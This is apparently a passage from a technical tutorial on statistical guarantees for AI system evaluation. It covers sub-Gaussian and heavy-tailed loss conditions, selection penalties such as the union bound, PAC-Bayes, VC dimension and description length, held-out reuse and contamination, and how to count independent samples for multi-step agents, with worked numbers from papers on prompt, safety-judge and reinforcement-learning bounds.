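The remaining option is to assume that very large losses are suitably rare. A loss is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter s if, for every number θ,

E[e^(θ(X − L_P))] ≤ e^(θ²s²/2)

This inequality is the conclusion of Hoeffding's lemma with s in place of B/2, so the rest of the derivation is unchanged and the margin is s × sqrt(2 ln(1/delta)/n). The lemma proves the inequality from the range, whereas here the company has to vouch for the inequality itself. The smallest valid s can also be much larger than the standard deviation. For the leak, the standard deviation is 10 and the smallest valid s is about 233.

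Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means*, reduce the extra width that comes from setting s cautiously high. The observed spread sets the main part of their intervals' width, and s enters through corrections that shrink as n grows. With 1,000 observations, s = 1 and 95% confidence, their intervals were about 23% narrower than standard sub-Gaussian intervals when the true standard deviation was 0.5, and 36% narrower when it was 0.25. They were 18% wider when the true standard deviation was 1, equal to s.

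They also replace the sub-Gaussian condition with a known limit on the average of some power, above two, of the deviation from the mean. This admits losses with far heavier tails. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) extends this to any power above one, but the limit must still be known in advance, and the intervals must widen without bound as that limit increases.

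Some conditions are relative to the expected loss itself. Li and Mou (2026), in *GAV*, evaluate programs that language-model agents write to solve the equations of fluid flow and similar problems. The loss is the program's error against a known solution, and nothing caps it. They assume that the loss divided by its mean is *sub-exponential*, which resembles the sub-Gaussian condition but applies only to small θ, with parameters ν and κ. When n test problems come from the target distribution, the observed average is then off by at most this fraction of the expected loss:

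ν × sqrt( 2 ln(2/delta) / n ) + κ × ln(2/delta) / n

With ν = κ = 1, a thousand problems determine the expected loss to within 9%. Li and Mou describe the condition as standard and note that bounded losses satisfy it. The leak satisfies it only with ν of at least 100, which raises the permitted error to more than 850%. The condition is reasonable for numerical errors that vary by a modest factor from problem to problem, but it gives almost no information about rare disasters.

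*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* uses a limit on the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In its simulations with heavy-tailed losses, ceilings based on the bell curve failed far more often than they should have. Ceilings based on this ratio failed no more often than they should have, but were much wider. For the leak, the ratio is 100. Even a company that knew this would have to test about 30,000 tickets without a leak to get a finite ceiling, and an agent that leaks an address on one ticket in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of getting through that many without a leak.

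## The cost of choosing the system with the same data

The bounds so far assume that the company finished its agent before anyone drew the test tasks. Most companies instead search through candidate agents and keep the one that scores best on those tasks. The winner's score is then partly luck, and the fixed-system formula doesn't account for that.

Suppose the engineers want an agent that decides whether a ticket deserves a refund. They write 1,000 prompts, each no better than a coin toss, with an expected loss of 0.5, and test them all on the same 1,000 tickets. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the best one will show a loss of about 0.45. Adding the usual margin of 0.039 gives a ceiling of 0.49, which is below the prompt's true expected loss. The formula would give a false ceiling in fewer than 1% of samples for a single prompt named in advance, but it does so in more than 99.9% of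 samples for the prompt that scores best on the tickets.

### The union bound

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This rule is the *union bound*:

Pr[A_1 or … or A_M] ≤ Pr[A_1] + … + Pr[A_M]

Let A_j be the event that Hoeffding's bound fails for candidate j. If the engineers wrote all M candidates before drawing the sample, the fixed-system formula covers each of them separately. Now give each candidate a failure probability of delta/M instead of delta. The M probabilities add up to delta, so with probability at least 1 − delta every candidate satisfies

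L_P(h) ≤ L_S(h) + B × sqrt( ln(M/delta) / (2n) )

This bound holds for all the candidates at once, so it holds for whichever one the engineers choose, however they choose it. The extra ln M under the square root is the selection penalty. With n = 1,000, M = 1,000 and delta = 0.05, the margin rises from 0.039 to 0.070. The ceiling for the best coin-tossing prompt becomes 0.52, which is correctly above its true rate of 0.5.

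The penalty grows very slowly with the number of candidates, but that number can be enormous. There are 100,000^200, or 10^1000, possible prompts of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000.

| Candidates | Margin with 1,000 tasks | Margin with 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.070 | 0.007 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.092 | 0.009 |
| 10^1000 | 1.07 | 0.11 |

For a free choice among all those prompts, a thousand tasks give a vacuous bound, while a hundred thousand give a usable one.

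M has to count every candidate the search could have returned on any sample. If engineers write 500 prompts before running any of them, M is 500. An optimiser may also test only 500 prompts, but it writes each new one in response to earlier scores, so a different sample would have led it to different prompts. Unless something limits which prompts the optimiser could have reached, M is the number of all prompts of the permitted length.

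The union bound doesn't need the candidates' errors to be independent, but it is looser than necessary when they overlap. A thousand rewordings of one prompt will mostly fail on the same tickets, which leaves little room for one to score well by luck, yet the union bound adds as large a correction as it would for a thousand unrelated prompts. Seldin makes the same point about prediction rules, that the richness of the set matters and the number of rules is only a proxy for it.

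With a rich enough set, though, the chosen system can fit the sample perfectly and still predict poorly. Seldin gives the example of predicting from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an odd or an even day. There are 2n students, the sample contains n draws, and the candidates are all 2^(2n) ways of assigning "odd" or "even" to the IDs. Some candidate always fits the sample perfectly, but its answers for students outside the sample are only guesses. Those students make up at least half of the total, so its expected loss is at least 1/4. The union bound's margin is at least 0.83 for every n. That is looser than necessary, but no valid margin could shrink to zero as n grows, because the gap between sample loss and expected loss stays at least 1/4.

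### Unequal shares and short descriptions

Nothing forces the company to divide delta equally. It can treat delta as a budget and give each candidate h a share π(h), as long as it fixes the shares before seeing the sample and they add up to at most 1. The same proof then gives

L_P(h) ≤ L_S(h) + B × sqrt( ( ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/delta) ) / (2n) )

Equal shares of 1/M bring back the previous formula. Unequal shares give a narrower margin to candidates that looked promising beforehand and a wider one to the rest. They also allow an infinite list of candidates, because the i-th can get a share of 1/(i(i + 1)) and these fractions add up to 1. A poor guess about which candidates will do well only makes the bound looser, but raising a candidate's share after it has scored well invalidates the bound.

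One general way to set the shares is by length. Write every candidate as a string of bits, in a code where no complete string is the beginning of another. The quantities 2^(−length) then add up to at most 1, a fact called Kraft's inequality, so each can serve as a share. A candidate with a description of |h| bits pays

ln(1/π(h)) = |h| × ln 2

or about 0.69 per bit. Seldin presents the bound with unequal shares under the name Occam's razor: of two systems with the same training loss, the one with the larger share, here the shorter description, gets the lower ceiling. The description only has to cover what the search chose. A base model that the company downloaded before drawing its sample costs nothing, however many billions of parameters it has.

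A description can also consist of pointers to the data. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) reviews this idea, called *sample compression*, for systems fully determined by a few training examples. A prompt that shows the agent five solved tickets is an example. If the engineers may pick any five of 1,000 tickets, in any order, and nothing else about the prompt varies, there are about 10^15 possible prompts. Each prompt is built without the other 995 tickets, so its observed loss can be measured on them, and the margin is 0.14.

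### PAC-Bayes

*PAC-Bayes* bounds replace the choice of one candidate with a choice of probabilities. Before seeing the sample, the company fixes a *prior* π over the candidates, which plays the part of the shares. Afterwards it may use the data in any way it likes to choose a *posterior* ρ, and the agent draws a fresh candidate from ρ for every task. Bazinet and colleagues give the standard form, due to McAllester and tightened by Maurer. With probability at least 1 − delta, for every ρ at once,

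E_ρ[L_P(h)] ≤ E_ρ[L_S(h)] + B × sqrt( ( KL(ρ, π) + ln(2 × sqrt(n)/delta) ) / (2n) )

Here E_ρ is the mean over candidates drawn from ρ, and KL(ρ, π) is the mean under ρ of ln(ρ(h)/π(h)), which measures how far the data moved ρ from the prior π.

The proof replaces the union bound with a *change of measure*. For any function f of the candidate,

E_ρ[f(h)] ≤ KL(ρ, π) + ln E_π[e^(f(h))]

Let f(h) = 2n × (L_P(h) − L_S(h))²/B². For a fixed candidate, the mean of e^(f(h)) over random samples is at most 2 × sqrt(n). Because the prior π doesn't depend on the sample, the average of e^(f(h)) over π also has a mean of at most 2 × sqrt(n). By Markov's inequality, that average is below 2 × sqrt(n)/delta with probability at least 1 − delta. Substituting this into the change of measure gives a bound on the mean squared gap under ρ. The square of the mean gap is at most the mean squared gap, so taking the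 square root gives the formula.

If ρ puts everything on one candidate h, KL(ρ, π) equals ln(1/π(h)), which is the description-length penalty. If ρ equals π, no selection has taken place and the KL term is zero. Suppose that 1,000 prompts have equal prior shares and 100 of them do about equally well. The KL term is ln 1,000, or 6.9, for keeping one prompt and ln 10, or 2.3, for drawing at random from the hundred. With 1,000 tickets, this reduces the PAC-Bayes margin from 0.084 to 0.069, barely below the plain union bound's 0.070, because the extra term ln(2 × sqrt(n)) in the PAC-Bayes bound offsets most of the reduction in KL. PAC-Bayes is more useful when the candidates form a continuum, such as real-valued weights, because any single point then has a prior share of zero.

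### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Vapnik and Chervonenkis handled infinite sets of yes/no rules by counting the different patterns of answers the rules give on n cases, of which there are at most 2^n. Two rules that give the same pattern have the same training loss, so the sample can't have influenced the choice between them. The *VC dimension* d of a set of rules is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines through the origin of a plane can split two points in all four ways, but Seldin notes that they can split three points in at most six of the eight ways, so their VC dimension is 2. Once n exceeds d, the number of patterns grows only like a power of n. With d = 10 and 1,000 cases, it stays below 10^24, compared with about 10^301 possible patterns, and the margin shrinks roughly like sqrt(d × ln(n)/n).

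*Rademacher complexity* measures the scope for luck on the sample itself. Toss a fair coin for each task to get a sign s_i of +1 or −1, and look for the candidate whose losses follow the signs most closely:

R = E[ max over h of (1/n) × ( s_1 × loss(h, t_1) + … + s_n × loss(h, t_n) ) ]

R is averaged over the coin tosses, and the margin is 2R + 3B × sqrt( ln(2/delta) / (2n) ). A set of near-identical prompts has a small R however many prompts it contains, so this margin avoids the union bound's excessive penalty for large sets of similar candidates. A set that can produce any pattern of 0/1 losses has R = 1/2, because some candidate fails exactly where the coin shows +1, and the margin exceeds 1.

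### The objection from large networks

Large neural networks come close to that worst case. Chiyuan Zhang and co-authors showed in 2016 that standard image networks could perfectly learn a training set with randomly assigned labels. When the labels are drawn at random from ten classes, the expected loss is 0.9 and the training loss is 0. A margin that depends only on the network's architecture and the number of examples must therefore be at least 0.9, even when the same network learns real labels and does well on new images.

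In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter constructed examples where even a bound restricted to the networks that training tends to produce must be close to 1, although those networks make few errors on new cases. For each trained network in these examples, there is a dataset, as likely as the real training set, that the network gets almost entirely wrong. A bound that covers all pairs of networks and datasets has to allow for this pair.

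*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) restates the objection for language models, for which classical bounds typically exceed 100% error. For example, a model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes 112 billion bits to describe, so the union bound's margin doesn't drop below 1 until there are about 39 billion independent tasks.

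The objection holds for a search over all the weights. A company that adapts an existing model searches a much smaller space, and two recent studies obtained bounds below 100% by correcting only for the search over adaptations.

### Bounds for prompts

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) describes a search for a prompt that would make Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, recognise hate speech in online comments. Each prompt's share of delta was the probability that a language model gave to its text, so natural wording carried only a small penalty in the bound. In some runs the language model was first given a short introduction about hate-speech classification, which reduced the penalty for relevant prompts further. An automatic optimiser edited prompts for 200 steps, targeting the bound with delta = 0.1 in most runs and accuracy alone in one.

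| Target of the search | Cost of the prompt, ln(1/π) | Training loss | Test loss | Published bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with introduction | 83.3 | 0.087 | 0.141 | 1.63 |
| Bound, no introduction | 44.5 | 0.133 | 0.149 | 0.88 |
| Bound, with introduction | 17.4 | 0.131 | 0.112 | 0.47 |

Searching for the most accurate prompt produced a long, legalistic question about hatred towards groups, while searching for the prompt with the best bound produced "Is this hate speech?" If that second prompt is five tokens long, a uniform prior over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have given it a complexity penalty of about 58 instead of 17.4.

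The published figure of 0.47 needs a correction. The paper's formula is Langford's pocket-calculator formula with the cost of the prompt added:

L_P ≤ L_S + sqrt( 2 × L_S × C/n ) + 2C/n, where C = ln(1/π(h)) + ln(2 × sqrt(n)/delta)

With the paper's numbers and n = 160 comments, this gives 0.61. It gives 0.47 only if the last term is counted once instead of twice. The conclusion still holds, because solving the underlying KL inequality exactly gives about 0.37. The optimiser also ran promising prompts on more comments, so n depended on the results, and a further union bound over possible values of n would raise the bound to about 0.40. That is still far above the test loss of 0.11, and Madras and colleagues say their bound is not necessarily low enough to be useful. They also caution that the confidence intervals for the test losses overlap, so the table doesn't establish that minimising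 the bound yields better prompts.

The experiment also used a third prior, built from prompts found by an earlier run on the same task. Such a prior is valid only if the comments used in the earlier run are separate from those used to compute the bound, and the paper describes no such split for this experiment.

### Bounds for fine-tuned judges

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) obtained much lower ceilings for safety judges, language models that classify another model's answers as safe or unsafe. They adapted five existing judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to four datasets of 792 to 300,567 labelled examples. They froze the original weights and trained only a small add-on, called an adaptor, which they then rounded to a few bits per number and compressed. The length of the compressed file determined the penalty,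 so the same examples could be used both to train the adaptor and to compute the bound.

Ordinary adaptors, made with a common method, LoRA, gave vacuous bounds in every case. On the largest dataset, they took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to describe, and even the shortest description would add 0.96 to the observed loss under the Hoeffding-style formula. The smallest form of the new version, LoRA-GT, needs only 80 bits on an 8-billion-parameter judge with 32 layers. It has one trainable 2-bit number per layer, for 64 bits, plus a 16-bit scale. The whole network shares that scale because storing a separate one for each layer would take 512 bits.

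On the largest dataset, LoRA-GT's ceilings on the error rate were between 0.169 and 0.226 at 95% confidence. An 80-bit adaptor adds only about 0.011 there, so nearly all of the ceiling comes from errors the judges actually made. With 792 examples, the same adaptor would add about 0.21. LoRA-GT's small adaptors were also less accurate than ordinary LoRA's, with test error 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher on the largest dataset. Rounding to 2 bits gave the lowest average ceilings on the two small datasets, while 4 bits did better on the two large ones, where saving a few bits lowered the ceiling by less than the extra errors raised it.

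The description must include every choice made using the sample. Lamb and colleagues note that a prompt fixed before the sample is drawn adds nothing to the description's length, but a prompt chosen with the sample must be included, as must the choice among several adaptor settings. Picking one of K settings adds log2(K) bits, rounded up.

A ceiling for the compressed judge doesn't cover the original one. Bazinet and colleagues close this gap with a fresh set of unlabelled cases. A large model can be wrong on a case only if a small surrogate is also wrong there or the two disagree, so

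L_P(large) ≤ L_P(surrogate) + Pr[the two disagree]

If the surrogate's ceiling is 0.15 and the models disagree on 4% of 5,000 fresh cases, Hoeffding's inequality bounds their disagreement rate at 0.057. Adding the two bounds gives the large model a ceiling of 0.207. Each bound can fail with probability 0.05, so the result holds with 90% confidence. The 5,000 cases need no reviewer, so they cost far less than scored tickets.

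### Using a held-out set once

Testing the finished agent on held-out tickets avoids the selection penalty, because the agent is a fixed system with respect to those tickets, even if it came from a search over billions of weights.

Tickets held out for testing can't be used to build the agent. Suppose the company has n tickets and M ready-made candidates. It can score every candidate on all the tickets and apply the union bound, or choose a candidate on half the tickets and test it on the other half. The two methods give the same margin when M = 1/delta, which is 20 at the usual delta of 0.05. Splitting the tickets gives a smaller margin only when M is larger than that. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 tickets, the margin is 0.055 with the split and 0.070 with the union bound.

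For the safety judges, the comparison favours holding data out. Reserving a tenth of the largest dataset would give a Hoeffding margin of 0.007 for any judge, including the more accurate ones with ordinary adaptors. With 792 examples, reserving half would give a margin of 0.06 instead of 0.21, but would halve the training data. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal bound the error of a frozen language model using the number of distinct internal features it uses, and their bounds become non-vacuous from about 50,000 samples. They acknowledge that a standard Hoeffding bound would be numerically tighter, but they prefer a description-length bound because it offers a reason why a system generalises, while a held-out score can show only that it does. For a company that just wants the lowest valid upper bound on error, a held-out set is usually the better choice.

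### Reuse and contamination

The advantage lasts only until the engineers change the agent in response to its held-out score and test it again on the same tickets.

The union bound can still cover versions written in response to earlier test results, provided the engineers learn only those results from the tickets. Suppose they test 20 versions on 1,000 held-out tickets and after each test learn only whether the version beat the best so far. Each version depends on the sequence of yes/no answers before it, so fewer than 2^20 versions are possible, and the margin is 0.092. Twenty versions fixed in advance would have a margin of 0.055. If the engineers see the exact number of failures each time, each result has 1,001 possible values and the margin rises to 0.26. If they also read the failed transcripts, the number of versions they might write next is too large for the bound to be useful.

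In *The Reusable Holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and co-authors proposed a way to slow overfitting to held-out data that is reused. Analysts never see the held-out data. They submit each candidate system to a program, which compares its average score on the training data with its average score on the held-out data. If the two nearly agree, the program returns the training average, which reveals very little about the held-out tasks. If they differ, it returns the held-out average with random noise added and counts this against a fixed budget. Analysts can test far more candidates than there are held-out tasks, provided that few of the candidates overfit the training data.

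In practice, reusing a test set has sometimes done less damage than the worst case allows. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and co-authors followed the original collection procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet, an image benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that had done better on the old images also did better on the new ones. Recht and co-authors attributed the fall mainly to slightly harder images, not to overfitting through reuse. This is reassuring about the ranking of models, but an upper bound on error computed from the old test set would still have been wrong for the new one.

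*Contamination*, where test tasks or close copies of them were already in the base model's training data, is harder to correct. Say a model has memorised the answers to 300 questions of a 1,000-question benchmark and fails 40% of the rest. Its measured loss is 0.28 and Hoeffding's ceiling is 0.32, but its failure rate on new questions is 0.40. A larger benchmark with the same share of leaked questions narrows the margin but leaves the measured loss too low. A selection penalty doesn't correct the ceiling either, because it leaves out the base model's billions of weights, which the leaked questions helped shape.

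For the judge bounds, Lamb and colleagues also require a base model that is independent of the sample. They write that they are not aware of their benchmarks being in the base models' training data, which is weaker than having checked. Scoring can leak information as well. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* warns that learned evaluators can create dependencies that invalidate a certificate, so that a system appears certified while violating its safety constraints. A company can reduce both risks by writing new tasks after it has frozen the model, keeping them private, and having people who took no part in the training score the results.

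## Counting independent samples when an agent acts over many steps

A support agent that handles 1,000 held-out tickets in 20 steps each produces 20,000 steps. Even if a reviewer marks every step as right or wrong, n in Hoeffding's formula is 1,000, the number of independently sampled tickets, because steps within a ticket can depend on one another. Using n = 20,000 would wrongly cut the margin from 0.039 to 0.009.

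The steps of an episode can't be counted as separate samples, because the formula requires independent samples and the steps depend on one another. Suppose the agent opens the wrong customer's account on 8% of tickets, which makes every step it takes on those tickets wrong. The observed error rate then varies from sample to sample as much as it would with 1,000 independent marks. A ceiling set 0.009 above the observed rate falls below the true rate in about 16% of samples, although the company chose a delta of 5%.

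Weaker dependence between steps reduces the effective sample size less. If every pair of steps in an episode had a correlation of 0.1, the average over 20,000 steps would vary about as much as an average over 6,900 independent steps. But a company rarely knows this correlation, and a guarantee can't be based on a guess.

Robots have the same problem. Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* that each motion constrains what a robot can observe next, so its data are strongly correlated in time, and that simply collecting more data doesn't solve this. For example, a robot that drives around one warehouse for a week records millions of sensor readings, but they all come from that warehouse.

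The safe choice is to give each episode a single loss and let n be the number of independently drawn tasks. Hoeffding's proof requires independence only between the n terms, so the steps within an episode can depend on one another in any way.

The episodes must still be independent, so before each episode the company must reset everything the agent can change. If refunds for all the test tickets come from one account, for example, early refunds can empty it and make later tickets fail.

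The same count applies to a system of several models. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (Su and Wu, 2026) compares one language model that writes a whole response with several that write successive segments of it. In both cases, one prompt with its complete response counts as one sample. If a planner, a solver and a checker work together on 1,000 tickets, they therefore supply 1,000 samples, not 3,000.

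### Repeated runs of the same task

A language-model agent may solve a ticket on one run and fail it on the next, so companies often run each ticket several times. Let p(t) be the agent's probability of failing task t. With n tasks and r independent runs of each, the variance of the observed loss is

V_task/n + V_run/(n × r)

where V_task is the variance of p(t) from task to task, and V_run is the average of p(t) × (1 − p(t)), the variance between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only the second term.

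If an agent fails each ticket with probability 0.12 on every run, V_task is zero, and ten runs on each of 500 tickets are as informative as one run on each of 5,000 tickets. If it instead always fails the same 12% of tickets, its expected loss is still 0.12, but V_run is zero and the extra runs on each ticket only repeat the first result.

Hoeffding's bound has to hold for both agents. The average of r runs on one ticket is a single number between 0 and 1, and the 500 averages are independent, so the margin is 0.055 whether the company runs each ticket once or a hundred times. The exact binomial bound doesn't apply to the pooled runs, because they aren't independent trials. Betting-based and empirical Bernstein bounds do apply to the 500 averages, and they become narrower if repeating the runs makes the averages less variable.

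If the company can run 5,000 episodes, using 5,000 tickets once each never gives a larger variance than using 500 tickets ten times each. Repetition makes sense when tasks are scarce or expensive to write. Repeated runs also show which tickets the agent handles unreliably, which a single run can't.

### Losses that add up over an episode

Giving each episode one loss settles n, but the loss range can still depend on the length of the episode. If every step can lose between 0 and 1 and the episode's loss is the sum over H steps, then B = H and the margin becomes

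H × sqrt( ln(1/delta) / (2n) )

For the support agent, with 20 steps per ticket and 1,000 tickets, the margin is 0.77 wrong steps per ticket. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 60,000 tickets, 400 times as many as a one-step loss would need, because the required number grows with the square of H.

Dividing the sum by H brings B back to 1 and the margin to 0.039, but this only changes the units from the number of wrong steps to the share of steps that are wrong. A single pass/fail mark for the whole episode also has B = 1, however long the episode lasts, but it doesn't count the mistakes.

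A sum also needs a limit on the number of steps. Without one, the loss can grow without limit when an agent is stuck in a loop, so the sum has no known range. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, often handles this by *discounting*, which means multiplying the reward at step h by γ^(h−1), where γ is slightly below 1. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted sum can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

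### Policies tested on sampled environments

Robotics researchers used whole episodes as samples before language-model agents became common. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020), which extends work from 2018, treats each environment as a data point. An environment is anything outside the robot that affects the outcome, such as an arrangement of obstacles, a gust of wind or an object to pick up. The robot runs its policy (its rule for choosing actions) in each sampled environment, and the whole run gets one cost between 0 and 1. The existing PAC-Bayes bound then applies without a new proof.

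In one experiment, a simulated vehicle drove for 100 time steps through a field of 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. Its cost was 1 if it hit anything and 0 otherwise. Majumdar and colleagues chose probabilities over 50 steering rules by minimising the PAC-Bayes bound, with delta = 0.01. They estimated the true cost from 100,000 further environments:

| Training environments | Ceiling on expected cost | Estimated true cost |
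|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.178 | 0.087 |
| 500 | 0.135 | 0.084 |
| 1,000 | 0.121 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 0.096 | 0.083 |

The first row already involves 10,000 time steps per steering rule, but its upper bound is far higher than the one for 10,000 environments. The extra environments hardly improved the driving and mostly reduced the uncertainty about how good it was.

The method also worked for a neural network that controlled where a robot arm grasped an object. With 2,000 training objects, the guaranteed success rate was 70.6%. For a small drone, 1,000 simulated obstacle courses gave a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, and the real drone then succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. Those flights alone show only that the success rate is above about 72%, at 95% confidence. They also took place in a real netted area, while the guarantee applies to the simulated courses.

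Majumdar and colleagues also allow for randomness that the designer doesn't control, such as disturbances during a run. They treat the disturbance as an extra part of the randomly drawn policy. The disturbance has the same distribution in the prior and the posterior, so it adds nothing to the KL term, and the selection penalty stays the same.

Kostas, Chandak and colleagues (2021), in *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning*, used the same unit for general reinforcement learning. They modelled each environment as a *Markov decision process*, the standard model in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. Their algorithms train on some of these environments and give probabilistic guarantees of safety on others from the same distribution.

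### Getting information from the steps inside an episode

Counting each episode as one sample can waste information. If a robot encounters many unrelated situations in one long run, the run provides more information about its policy than a single score does. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2026) uses some of this information by measuring how quickly later states become nearly independent of earlier ones.

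The measure is the *mixing time*, t_mix. It is the number of steps after which the distribution of the state is almost the same wherever the process started. The proof first asks how much one step can matter. With n episodes and rewards between 0 and R, changing the reward at step h alters the average discounted return by at most γ^(h−1) × R/n. An inequality for Markov chains due to Daniel Paulin turns these limits into a margin, and the usual change of measure extends it to every posterior ρ at once:

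R × sqrt( t_mix × (1 − γ^(2H)) / (1 − γ²) × ( KL(ρ, π) + ln(sqrt(2)/delta) ) / n )

Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for reinforcement learning required a number of samples that grew as 1/(1 − γ)^4, which is 100 million for γ = 0.99, ignoring other factors. In the new bound, the number grows as 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for the same γ. Zitouni and colleagues tested the new bound on simulated walking and running robots, where the guaranteed return rose during training as the policies improved.

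For long episodes and γ = 0.99, the squared margin contains a factor of about 50 × t_mix. Treating each episode's discounted return as one number with a range of 100R gives a factor of 5,000. Apart from small differences in the logarithms, the new bound is narrower only if the mixing time t_mix is below about 100 steps. Zitouni and colleagues tried fixed values of t_mix from 1, which treats the steps as independent, to 1,000. At 1,000, the margin is about three times as wide as the per-episode margin.

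The mixing time also has to be estimated. Overestimating it only loosens the bound, but underestimating it can make the guarantee false. Zitouni and colleagues estimate it from how quickly correlations in the rewards and state features decay, and keep the largest estimate so far. Keeping the largest is a sensible precaution, but delta doesn't cover the chance that the estimate is still too low.

The method suits a running robot, which returns to similar postures many times a minute. It suits the support agent much less well, because a language-model agent usually keeps the transcript of its conversation. Its state at step 20 still contains the customer's first message, so later steps depend on the first one throughout the episode. The company is better off counting tickets as independent samples.

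### A bound for models trained on checkable answers

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives a bound for language-model agents, including some that query a database over several turns. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for instance by running tests on generated code, and the model learns to produce answers that pass.

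A prompt is one task, and the model writes r answers to each of n prompts. Let A be the model's mean loss on those n prompts over all the answers it might generate. The gap between expected and observed loss then has two parts:

L_P(h) − L_S(h) = [L_P(h) − A] + [A − L_S(h)]

The first bracket is the prompt error, which comes from sampling only n prompts. The second is the generation error, which comes from sampling only r answers to each prompt. Once the prompts are fixed, the n × r answers are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies even though some prompts are harder than others.

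Each candidate model generates its own random answers. But the union bound compares all candidates on one sample, so the randomness in that sample can't depend on which candidate is running.

The *Gumbel-max trick* separates the model's scores from the randomness in sampling. Before each token, the model gives every possible token v a score s_v. The sampler then picks v with probability proportional to e^(s_v/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. The trick gets the same probabilities by adding a random number ξ_v to each s_v/τ and taking the token with the highest total. The ξ_v are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, so each can be written as −ln(E_v), where E_v is an exponential random variable with mean 1.

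The token with the highest total is then the one with the smallest E_v/e^(s_v/τ). These quantities behave like random waiting times, each with its own rate e^(s_v/τ). The chance that a given waiting time is the shortest is proportional to its rate, so each token is chosen with the probability required for sampling.

The noise doesn't depend on the model, so in principle someone could draw a table of random numbers for every position and token before training starts. A prompt and its table together determine each candidate's answer and loss, so all the candidates are evaluated on the same random sample.

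Theorem 1 of the paper gives half of delta to each kind of error and divides each half among the candidates by description length. If a model's update takes C bits to describe, then with probability at least 1 − delta every candidate satisfies

L_P(h) ≤ L_S(h) + B × (1 + 1/sqrt(r)) × sqrt( ( C × ln 2 + 2 × ln C + ln(2/delta) ) / (2n) )

The term 2 × ln C accounts for the extra length needed to mark where the description ends. Zhu and colleagues state the result as a lower bound on expected reward, which is a lower bound on accuracy when scores are pass/fail.

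The split shows where the errors come from, but the proof doesn't need it. For a fixed candidate, average the loss over the r answers to each prompt. The resulting n averages are independent, each with range B and mean L_P, so applying Hoeffding's inequality to them gives the same margin without the factor 1 + 1/sqrt(r). That factor is only 1.125 with 64 answers per prompt, but it is 2 with one answer per prompt, so Theorem 1 would then double the margin unnecessarily.

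The theorem extends to conversations with several turns. If the environment responds predictably, as a fixed database does, the prompt and the noise for all the turns determine the whole episode. If the environment is random, its randomness must also come from noise that doesn't depend on the model. Zhu and colleagues exclude live tools and environments that change between training and use. Extra turns make each episode longer but don't change n, the number of prompts.

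### Fitting the training into a few thousand bits

The bound depends on the length of the final model's description, not on the search that produced it. Zhu and colleagues take advantage of this by training two models, a teacher and a student, from Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model. The teacher is trained with an ordinary LoRA adaptor, while the student can change very little. The student generates its own answers and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities token by token, which provides much more guidance than a single pass/fail mark.

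The student's adaptor has 16 trainable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in all. Fixed random matrices, identical for every candidate, turn those numbers into changes to the weights. After training, Zhu and colleagues round each number to one of five values. For mathematics, the rounded numbers take 7,642 bits, the five values take 80, and recording how many values were used, from ten possible options, takes 4, so C = 7,726.

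The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Training the small adaptor directly on pass/fail marks, without a teacher, lowered the guarantees by 15% on average. A standard LoRA adaptor on the same base model gave only vacuous bounds.

Scoring 64 answers to every training prompt would take a lot of compute, so Zhu and colleagues score a random subsample of 4,096 prompts in each domain. This adds a third source of error, so delta is split three ways. The extra margin is B × sqrt( ln(3/delta) / (2 × 4,096) ), which needs no description-length term as long as the model was final before the subsample was drawn.

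For mathematics, n is 456,285 and delta is 0.05. The quantity C × ln 2 + 2 × ln C + ln(3/delta) comes to 5,377, and the prompt error's margin is sqrt(5,377/912,570), or 0.077. Dividing by sqrt(64) gives 0.010 for the generation error, and the subsample adds 0.022. The same calculation for all four domains gives:

| Domain | Training prompts | Description (bits) | Prompt error | Generation error | Subsample | Total margin |
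|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 0.077 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.109 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 0.049 | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.077 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 0.054 | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.083 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 0.033 | 0.004 | 0.022 | 0.060 |

These totals agree with the published result that the guaranteed accuracies lie 6 to 11 percentage points below the students' measured accuracies. The guarantees also exceed the base model's measured accuracy by 9 to 51 points, so the training taught the model something that carries over to new prompts from the same source. As with the safety judges, this holds only if the base model hadn't already learned from the sampled prompts. It may have learned from the mathematics problems, which come from a collection published in 2024, because it came out in 2026.

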